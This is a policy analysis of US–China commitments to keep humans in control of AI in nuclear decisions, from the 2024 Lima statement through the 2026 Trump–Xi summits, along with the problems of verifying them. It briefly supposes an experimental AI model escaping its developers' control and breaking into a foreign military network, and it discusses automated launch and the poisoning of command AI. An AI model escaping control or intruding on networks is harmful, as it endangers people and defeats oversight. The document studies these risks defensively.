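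The statement permits AI to propose targets as long as a person decides whether to attack. Su and colleagues describe an American process in which Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, check and select targets, and the secretary of defense approves the plans. Software could help with each step and still leave the decision to the president. The broader standard would also permit this, but it would require people to take part in any selection that is critical to informing the president.

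The risk remains that software will leave out good options, as Kimball (2026) also warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how much the choice of options can matter. Military doctrine favoured destroying the Soviet weapons in Cuba before they were ready, but President Kennedy, whose experience had made him unusually cautious, disagreed. A program that had learned from the doctrine might well have ranked the strike first.

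Neither readout makes clear whether a leader could order retaliation and let software choose the targets. If "the decision to use" includes the choice of target, a human has to make that choice too. A strike on remote silos is very different from a strike on cities, and a leader who approved "retaliation" might have intended only one of them.

The statement is unclear about a system set in advance to retaliate if the leaders are killed. Suppose a leader sets up a machine in peacetime to fire if it detects nuclear explosions at home and nobody in the capital responds. A defender could say that the leader made the decision early, under conditions he had chosen, and with much more time to think than he would have had during an alarm. A critic would reply that he had only made a rule and the machine decided whether it applied.

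The critic has the better case, because the machine could register a broken communications link as the destruction of the government, and nobody could correct the error. The word "maintain" also suggests control that continues until the weapons are used, whereas the leader's control would have ended when he died. But a government determined to build such a system could still defend it without rejecting the Lima sentence outright.

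Washington's own rules are clearer. The informing-and-executing standard requires human involvement in executing the decision, so it would rule out a fully automatic system. In the 2025 defence authorisation act, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Congress also stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Both standards would permit a system that only passed launch authority to surviving officers, who then chose whether to fire.

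The statement permits an AI-run cyber operation that disrupts the other side's nuclear command, because a cyberattack is not a decision to use nuclear weapons. But such an attack could easily lead to one. If Chinese radar screens went blank during a war over Taiwan, leaders in Beijing might think a nuclear attack had begun. The Pentagon, for its part, said in 2018 that it would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks".

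American and Chinese experts have already discussed the danger. According to Su and colleagues, the risks these experts identified include spying on nuclear command networks, attacks on systems that serve both military and civilian users, and operations by third parties who want to provoke a war. A defender may be unable to tell spying from preparation for a strike.

One could argue that the presidents affirmed human control in general, including the other side's, so an attack on the other side's control would break the spirit of the statement. The White House sentence about prudent military AI would support that argument better, but the Chinese readout omits it. The two leaders were also far from agreement on cyber operations. Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at the same meeting, and Beijing dismissed the accusation in its readout as irrational and without evidence.

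The broader American standard has the same gap, because it concerns a government's own decisions. The Brookings article argues that a ban on letting AI start a nuclear war should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons and related systems. The same reasoning would extend to cyberattacks, but the presidents did not agree to either restriction.

### Legal status and follow-up

The statement is political and does not legally bind either country. If Washington automated its missiles, Beijing could accuse it of hypocrisy but not of breaking a treaty. Sullivan called the statement an agreement and told reporters that the readout would present it as one, but the readout uses the weaker word "affirmed". Shanahan calls it a "nonbinding consensus". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it also does not make either side's restraint conditional on the other's.

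The statement is also more a commitment by the two leaders than by their governments. Biden left office on 20 January 2025, while Xi stayed in power. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he said. The change of president mattered less than it might have for the US commitment, because that commitment also rests on US policy. The Trump administration told the NPT review conference in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

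China made a related commitment in its November 2025 arms control white paper. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, it called for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control. This commitment covers more weapons than the Lima sentence and states a purpose, which is to prevent unauthorised actions. But "ultimate responsibility" could still mean that a person answers for a decision that software largely shaped.

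Neither readout sets a date for further talks on the sentence on nuclear weapons, creates a working group or requires a report on how each side applies it. Sullivan said in Lima that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards further steps, but that he was not predicting any. He later told the Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue on AI and that they had not seemed particularly interested.

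*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, proposed an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima statement. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to put human control into practice.

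The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* notes that a more formal agreement would have to define autonomy. American and Chinese experts also use the term "nuclear command, control and communications" somewhat differently. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American one includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning and directing forces. A promise to keep "the system" under human control could therefore mean different things to each side, even if they agreed on what control means.

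Three weeks after Lima, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), an article that Su and colleagues cite, that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without accompanying benchmarks and governance. That is too dismissive when the risk is a machine launching by itself, because the Lima sentence is clear enough on that case without a benchmark. But it fairly describes how little the sentence does about a false warning.

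### Why narrow wording could suit both governments

Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* noted before the Lima meeting that the United States had almost nothing to lose because it had already made the commitment on its own. In a later Lawfare podcast, a guest who had interviewed several former heads of Strategic Command said they were all adamant about keeping a human in the loop. But the guest said this "isn't really the issue" because AI is entering threat identification and decision support.

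The Lima sentence restricts neither of those uses. Two days after the summit, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, outlined how AI could make American nuclear operations more efficient, according to CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. The informing-and-executing standard would also have allowed his plans, so Washington did not need the narrower wording to protect them. The Americans probably accepted that wording to get Xi's agreement. Its one advantage for them was that it gave Beijing no opening to ask which American actions counted as critical.

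China gained more than the United States from the statement's narrow scope, because it avoided questions about its warning centres. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observe that both governments disclose little about AI in nuclear command, and a rule that covers only the final decision lets them continue to do so.

The wording also avoided their older quarrel over first use, since neither president had to change his position on it.

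Russia's position may help explain why the Lima sentence refers only to "control" and omits "involvement", which is part of the Western nuclear standard. Su and colleagues report that Moscow has called discussion of the "forms and degrees of human involvement" in autonomous weapons inappropriate. The omission may be a coincidence. But if Beijing was worried about separating itself from Moscow, as Sullivan believed, leaving out a word that Russia disliked would have made the sentence easier to accept.

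## Human control in the Trump–Xi summits

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments discussed AI around all three meetings, but none of the published texts appears to repeat the Lima sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi called for human control of AI in general. American officials talked mainly about powerful AI models and who might misuse them. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed on a rule for military AI.

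The Trump administration has not disowned the Lima statement. The Department of War cited Beijing's affirmation of it in its December 2025 report on China. The administration also restated the broader informing-and-executing standard at the NPT review conference in May 2026, but only for American forces. There is no public sign that Trump has asked Xi to affirm the Lima statement again, or that Xi has offered to.

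### Beijing and the fear of outsiders

The AI talks in May were about a different danger. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent told CNBC that the United States had to keep its AI lead over China, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of that lead. He also said he did not want to stifle innovation.

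A protocol like that restricts what criminals or terrorists can do with a model, whereas the Lima sentence is about what two governments do with their own weapons. The two overlap if a third party uses AI to break into a nuclear command network, or to make one country's attack look like another's. The protocol might make either of these harder, but it would not require the governments to keep people in their warning centres.

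The May summit also produced a new official description of the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". Arms control specialists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has much reason to strike first or to race for more weapons, but Xi used the phrase more loosely when he spoke to Trump at the White House in September. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, reports that he wanted a relationship with cooperation at its core, limits on competition, manageable differences and the prospect of peace. Such a relationship might help nuclear talks, but the phrase doesn't commit either government to hold any.

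### Two versions of the September agreement

The Washington summit produced the first agreed wording on AI that both governments published in Trump's second term. The White House released its version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

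| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
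| Human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear or other military use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The passages are so similar that diplomats must have worked on them together. Neither mentions human control, even though Xi had raised it with Trump two days earlier.

In Li and Yan's account, Xi said that people must keep control of AI and that the two countries should jointly guard against its abuse. He also said that each should play to its strengths in AI instead of putting up defences against the other, which was probably a complaint about American export controls. Li and Yan present all of this as Xi's opinion. They report that Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. So China's own account doesn't show Trump agreeing with Xi on human control.

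The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Xi's sentence is vaguer than the one he affirmed in Lima, and wider, because it covers AI as a whole rather than one decision. His word, 管控, combines managing with controlling. A government could say that it manages AI because it licenses companies and tests their products, even if its warning centre relies on a program that nobody can question in time. It would be much harder to argue that people still controlled AI if a program could fire missiles without human approval. Xi's remark is therefore consistent with the Lima statement but can't replace it.

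The two governments also disagreed over what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But China's State Council kept writing "AI". Two months later, Xinhua's Chinese readout from Shenzhen used "super intelligence" (超级智能) for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) for Xi's. Perhaps Xi agreed only that Americans could use the new term.

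### The incident channel

Some commentators compared the channel for AI incidents to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent believed either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

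If "its own models" included military ones, a faulty missile-warning program would qualify. But Beijing would have to tell its main adversary, probably during a crisis, that its warning system was unreliable. It would have only minutes to do so, and a message that arrived after Chinese leaders had ordered retaliation would be useless.

The channel would be more useful in a slower kind of accident. If an experimental American model escaped its developers' control and broke into a Chinese military network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the break-in was a mistake and not the start of a war, provided Chinese officials believed the caller.

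A nuclear channel would need military officers, but the AI dialogue developed among economic officials. Bessent pressed for the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the two teams' exchanges on AI as part of consultations on trade and the economy, which would explain why both governments wrote of a "next" exchange when they announced the dialogue. Li and Yan name the foreign minister and the vice premier who handles trade among the Chinese officials at the White House talks, but nobody from the PLA. Their list is incomplete, so PLA officers may also have attended.

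The two militaries have a separate track. China's Foreign Ministry said both sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and on preventing crises between their forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The ministry's one-page statement gave few details. AI in nuclear command belongs partly to each track and could easily be left out of both, because the officials who discuss AI know about models and chips, and the officers who discuss crises are used to talking about ships and aircraft.

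### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release, and practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The report of his speech does not mention nuclear weapons.

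The phrase about human judgment came closer to Xi's language than anything in the September fact sheet. But it referred to AI in general, and Bessent mentioned it alongside testing models before release, which is a job for AI companies and their regulators. He left room to go further, because he expected the need to engage in "new areas of risk management" to grow as the technology advanced.

It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met, EconoTimes still described it as due. Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention a session of the dialogue, and there seems to have been no public record of a separate one by early December. The governments may count the summit itself as the promised exchange, since Bessent had tied the two together, or officials may have met without announcing it. Either way, there is no public evidence that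 the two sides discussed nuclear command.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Bessent made his claim about military AI in a CNBC interview on 20 November, after returning from China. Reuters quoted him in a report that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

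Those are three different rules. The first covers every military decision a program makes. Taken literally, it would require a person to approve each shot from an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles, if the gun's software counted as SI, and that would make the gun too slow to be useful. The second covers only major actions but would apply for as long as they lasted. The third covers only the start of a major operation, so software could choose the targets once a general had given the first order.

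Bessent was speaking on television, and the differences may not reflect what Trump and Xi said to each other. But without a text, there is no way to know which version they accepted. He introduced the last version with "when it says that both sides agree", which could refer to a document but could equally be loose phrasing.

He did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is a major military action on any ordinary reading, so all three versions would rule out a program that launched missiles by itself. Like the Lima sentence, they offer much less protection against false warnings, because a leader who acted on a false warning would still have been involved. Only the first version might also cover the earlier step of detecting an attack, and only if sorting radar tracks counts as a "military decision".

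Bessent's rule is broader than the Lima sentence in one respect, because it covers conventional war. It might also cover an AI-run cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command, which the Lima sentence permits, if both governments considered such an attack "major". But its requirement for human participation is weaker. Biden and Xi affirmed human "control", while Bessent spoke only of people being "involved", which would include an officer who presses a key because a computer prompts him to.

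The Chinese readout does not confirm the agreement. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. He did not single out weapons or military operations. The English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), has the same content. In both versions, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but the statement about AI is again attributed only to Xi.

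The White House does not seem to have published a text of the agreement either. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, and on the day of the summit Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he opposed regulating AI globally. These positions don't confirm Bessent's claim, but they are compatible with it, since two leaders can accept a limit on their own armed forces without wanting an international regulator.

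The table shows how the statements compare.

| Statement | What people should control or take part in | Names nuclear weapons | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Both governments |
| Xi in Washington, September 2026 | AI technology | No | China |
| Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI, "always" | No | China |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military decisions made by AI, or major military operations | No | Bessent, in an interview |

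There are two reasons to believe Bessent. A rule against launching major operations without a human would not have required a new concession from Xi, because China's November 2025 white paper on arms control had already called for human control of all relevant weapons systems. Xi also raised human control at both of the autumn summits, so the conversation in Shenzhen could plausibly have turned to weapons.

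But Bessent also had a motive to make the conversation sound like a deal. He listed the agreement among the trip's major achievements. Reuters judged that the trip had produced few tangible victories, and it came shortly after Trump's party lost control of Congress. The quarrel over "super intelligence" is another reason for caution, because there too, American officials announced an agreement that the Chinese text did not reflect. Trump and Xi most likely did say something about keeping people involved in military decisions, and Bessent presented it as a rule. That is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the Lima sentence, which Beijing published in Chinese and in English.

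The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they can settle the question with a single sentence in each side's readout.

### The three-power declaration

On the same day in Shenzhen, Xi and Trump met Vladimir Putin, and the three presidents issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has a preamble and four numbered points. The first three deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and limits on the International Criminal Court. AI does not appear in the document.

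In the fourth point, on nuclear weapons, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date for it.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the first sentence in Geneva in 1985, and the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, as Croucher (2026) recalls in the scathing commentary *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. The sentence also has little to do with false alarms, because a leader who sincerely believes that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war may still see incoming missiles on a screen and think the other side has just started one.

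According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the presidents announced no talks on a treaty to reduce their arsenals, which Trump has wanted since his first term. China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Putin acknowledged at a news conference that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

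There is no public evidence that any of the three governments proposed an AI clause, so its absence from the declaration should not be read as a refusal. The declaration is so short that it also omits the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Still, the meeting was an unusual opportunity because, with Putin present, all three could have affirmed the Lima sentence together, and Beijing would not have had to differ from Moscow over it. An attempt might also have failed if Moscow still objected to such language.

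The promise of a dialogue on nuclear risks may matter more. Xi has now promised in writing to join the kind of talks that Beijing suspended in 2024. That dialogue would be a more natural place to discuss AI in warning systems than talks led by finance officials. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. But as Croucher notes, the dialogue has no venue or agenda, and China's record since 2023 gives little reason to expect it soon.

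### The same governments in larger meetings

Both governments have been more visibly cautious in meetings where other countries wrote the text. At the military AI summit in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China joined the declaration on responsible use. This was a change for the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul blueprint in 2024 under the Biden administration.

The stated reasons for staying out of the declaration are thin, and the Chinese complaint about vague wording came from an expert, not the government. The American absence is consistent with Trump's dislike of global AI regulation, although a declaration of this kind doesn't regulate anyone. The United States did not withdraw its promise on nuclear weapons by staying out, since the administration repeated it three months later at the NPT conference.

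That statement and the Chinese white paper show fairly clearly what each side will put in writing when it controls the wording. Washington will promise human involvement at every critical step of a nuclear decision, but only for its own forces. Beijing will call for human control of weapons in general, without mentioning the steps that come before a nuclear decision, such as warning and assessment.

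The NPT conference could have brought the two positions closer, but it failed, so the American statement remains a national policy that China has never accepted.

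## Whether a promise of human control can be checked

Neither the Lima statement nor the rule that Bessent described after Shenzhen gives either government a way to check on the other. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the Shenzhen rule would work. Each government would have to find out for itself if the other broke either promise.

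### Why compliance is hard to observe

Cold War arms control mostly limited things that satellites could count. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, but that it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do. Satellites can photograph China's silo fields, but they would not show that engineers had installed a new program in a Chinese warning centre, because the building and its antennas would look the same.

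A system that complies with the Lima statement could differ from one that doesn't by a single setting, which controls whether a launch message waits for an officer's approval or goes out unless the officer cancels it. A government could let inspectors read the code and then change the setting after they left. To rule that out, inspectors would need continuous access to the computers that run nuclear command, which no nuclear power is likely to allow.

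Governments also have good reasons for secrecy, since explaining how a warning reaches the leadership would help an enemy interrupt it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, calls the way each military is adopting AI "a well-kept secret". China has an older reason for secrecy as well. Its arsenal was once so small that a first strike might have destroyed it, so it relied on what Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* calls "quantitative ambiguity". An attacker who didn't know how many weapons China had could not be confident of destroying them all.

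*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who uses the term "double black box" for government secrecy combined with the opacity of AI. Even with full access, an inspector might be unable to tell why a neural network had classed a radar track as a warhead, and the operators might not know either.

The operators are also hard to assess. An officer who agrees with the software 99 percent of the time may be checking every alert and finding that the software is nearly always right, or he may be approving whatever appears on the screen. The two habits produce almost the same record until the software makes a mistake.

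Airports have a partial solution to this problem. Some X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A missile force could plant errors in its exercises in the same way. Suppose an attentive crew catches 80 percent of planted errors and a deferential crew catches 10 percent. If each crew faced five planted errors, the attentive crew would catch at least three about 94 percent of the time, and the deferential crew less than 1 percent of the time. The catch rates are invented, but they suggest that a government could learn a lot about its own crews from a few drills. But a foreign government would have to take the results on trust, and crews who expect a test may be more alert than on an ordinary night.

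### What could serve as evidence

The remaining evidence is indirect. SIPRI's (2026) survey of AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States relied partly on technical journals, news and industry reports, which SIPRI considers crucial because official positions are unclear. Intelligence agencies have other sources, but those also have limits.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
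|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and manuals | Whether the rules require a person's order to launch, or a second sensor to confirm an attack | Whether crews follow the rules |
| Exercises | How quickly units fire after a simulated warning, and whether they ever reject one | How they would behave in a war, and which software they used |
| Procurement | What the PLA wants software to do | Whether suppliers delivered it and where the PLA installed it |
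| Defectors | How engineers set up a system and how officers really use it | Anything the defector did not see, or that has changed since |
| Intercepted communications | Whether a human order came before each simulated launch | What the person giving the order knew or checked |

These sources are better at exposing a violation than at confirming compliance. If intercepted messages showed launch orders going out ten seconds after every simulated warning, nobody would have had time to check much. But a gap of four minutes could result from either careful checking or slow communications.

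Chinese military exercises are probably Washington's best regular source of evidence. The Pentagon knew about the December 2024 missile salvo that outside analysts had missed, so it can evidently watch some drills closely. Procurement records have been less useful, since researchers linked none of the PLA's public requests for AI to nuclear command. A well-placed defector could reveal the most, but governments can't count on one. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet "dead hand" came from former Soviet officers and engineers, years after the system entered service.

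American officials might also find a violation and keep quiet about it, because publishing the evidence could reveal how they got it.

The Lima statement's narrow wording makes a violation even harder to catch. It permits AI in warning and advice, so the systems that intelligence agencies are most likely to find, such as a neural network that sorts radar tracks, would not violate it.

### The dispute over the promise's value

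Some people think the promise matters little because nobody wants to break it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI does not and will not decide whether to use nuclear weapons because that decision will always be political. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control specialist, told ChinaTalk that when he suggested in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea "weird" and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks removing the president from the decision would add a lot of risk for very little benefit.

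But McGuire thinks Russia has its automated dead hand because its leaders don't trust their people to use the weapons, and because the chain of command might fail if a strike killed the leadership. China may have versions of both problems. Xi has purged many senior officers, and Cunningham found no evidence in 2019 that anyone below the top leaders could order a launch if an attack killed them. There is no public sign that Beijing wants a dead hand, but the promise rules out an option that a government in its position might one day find tempting.

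The promise may also have been harder to get because it required Washington to give up nothing. Lawfare suggested after the Woodside summit that Beijing might have shown "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it.

Saltini and Pan's more serious objection is that the promise could do harm, because governments might believe that putting a human in the loop had dealt with the danger even if their systems were still prone to accidents. This would be a strong argument if the promise had replaced other safety work, but in the United States it did not. Three weeks before Lima, the White House had ordered agencies to test high-impact AI and limit automation bias. It is unclear whether China has equivalent rules for its nuclear forces.

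Sullivan is the promise's best-known defender. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, he conceded that it was "relatively low-hanging fruit" but said it showed that such agreements were possible. He has resisted that description elsewhere. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but he considers it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' readouts. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called it a "valuable first step" in War on the Rocks but added that much work remained. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) summarised a discussion in which participants saw opportunities to reduce risks even without an arms control treaty. The academy also noted that nonbinding agreements can still build trust.

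Two years after the promise, there is no public evidence that it has led the two governments to discuss how to carry it out. Experts outside government have made more use of it. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reports that several unofficial dialogues, between China and the United States and between China and Europe, are looking for ways to deepen the promise.

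The claim that the promise gives people a standard to cite is easier to support. The Department of War's 2025 report on China cites Beijing's affirmation. Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University, begins his recommendations by asking both leaders to reaffirm the principle. Because Xi has already endorsed it, a Chinese scholar can ask Beijing to go further without seeming to promote an American idea.

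CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, argues for technical talks in which working-level experts would settle what human control means in concrete terms. Stokes and Remler expect critics to say that diplomacy encourages accommodation. They reply that talks can also deliver firm warnings about how the United States would respond to particular behaviour.

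They also acknowledge China's poor record of keeping earlier promises, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, and say this calls for vigilance. That reply is weaker, because an automated launch system inside China would leave no traces in the United States until it fired. Americans could look for violations of the 2015 deal at home because hackers leave traces on their victims' computers.

### Red lines and a shared definition

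The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for agreements that turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Two months earlier, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang had proposed some in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson and Jiang both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

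According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, or attacking nuclear command systems, on its own. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

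The ban on autonomous cyberattacks would close a gap in the Lima statement, but it would reveal almost nothing about how China controls its own weapons. It would also be hard to enforce, because the victim might detect an intrusion without being able to tell whether a person had approved it.

A shared definition would reveal much more, because to agree on one, Chinese officials would have to say whether an officer who can only cancel a launch is in control of it, and whether a leader who has no time to question a warning is in control. The two sides might also disagree about the purpose of control. Jiang writes that reaffirming human control is meant to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions and to secure the leadership's "absolute control". On that reading, people in the middle of the chain are a risk as well as a safeguard. Their involvement matters more under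 the informing-and-executing standard. Jiang does not speak for Beijing, but China's November 2025 white paper gives human control a similar purpose.

The dialogue has already produced separate American and Chinese lists of AI terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, so experts can evidently do this kind of work. Officials have more to lose than experts, because Beijing would give up some useful ambiguity and Washington would have to say which actions it considers "critical". By mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

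In a May 2026 paper, Jiang goes further, suggesting that each side consider promising not to attack the AI systems in the other's nuclear command, including by poisoning their data. Washington would probably resist, because it has long wanted the option of disabling enemy missiles before launch, including by cutting their command links. The promise would also be hard to carry out because, as Jiang notes, nuclear command networks may be spread across many civilian and dual-use systems. An attacker would have to know which systems to avoid, and a government that listed them would be giving its adversary a set of targets.

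He also proposes a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms, starting in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. An article in War on the Rocks recommends a similar ban, along with verifiable measures based on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft. A ban is probably the easiest of the proposals to check, because satellites and patrols can see large drones and drone ships, though not what they carry. If Beijing refused, that would suggest it wanted to keep the option open. The two sides would first have to define "platform", because ballistic missiles are also unmanned.

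Jiang admits that his measures fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances. Xiao, who is at Tsinghua, raises a broader obstacle in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao thinks any confidence-building on AI would have to overcome the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes for its own safety look threatening to the other.

### Measures that do not depend on verification

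In November 2026, Lonergan argued that the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September were not arms control, because they had no verification or enforcement and would not restrain innovation. She judges them as confidence-building measures, which asks less of them and so avoids much of the verification problem. Such measures are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

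Under this approach, the two sides would exchange information, such as their views of AI's risks and notices of serious incidents, but would not ban anything. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* contains a more specific version, an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The proposed agreement would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. The article also suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning.

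China would decide what to disclose, so the immediate gain might be small. But American officials could compare China's disclosures with US intelligence, and the comparison would become more useful with each meeting. One notice about a fault in Chinese warning software would be more direct evidence than anything in the Pentagon's public reports, because it would confirm that the software existed.

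For the same reason, Beijing might never send one. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that Chinese officials wanted to stabilise the political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. A hotline might not help in an emergency, either. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman, who co-wrote *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. Washington also has reason to hesitate, because it would have to decide how much to tell its main rival about its failures.

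Even so, this may be the most realistic approach for now. INSS's *To Prevent a Great Power War* (2026) summarises an argument by Thomas Lynch of the US National Defense University that the conditions for US-China arms control are missing but that modest confidence-building measures could begin soon.

### Testing standards and numerical limits

The Perry World House project is at an earlier stage. Its researchers set out to identify short- and long-term measures that Beijing might accept and that different American leaders could support. They note that governments have not yet formally renounced AI-controlled launch.

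The researchers also think people exaggerate two common objections to agreements on AI: that the technology changes too fast, and that private companies build most of it. They argue that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. They see private development as an advantage, because the standards and tests for commercial AI are already partly public, and an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a secret military programme.

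An agreement along these lines might commit each government to test its warning software against a published standard for false alarms, without showing anyone the software. China's choice of standard would suggest how much error it would accept, and any results it released would reveal more. But commercial tests do not cover nuclear attacks, for which there is very little real data. Both militaries might also refuse to publish results, because a list of a program's weaknesses would help an enemy fool it. The Perry World House researchers themselves stress that AI's military effects depend on organisations more than on any single model, so a program could pass every test and still be used by an officer who never questions it.

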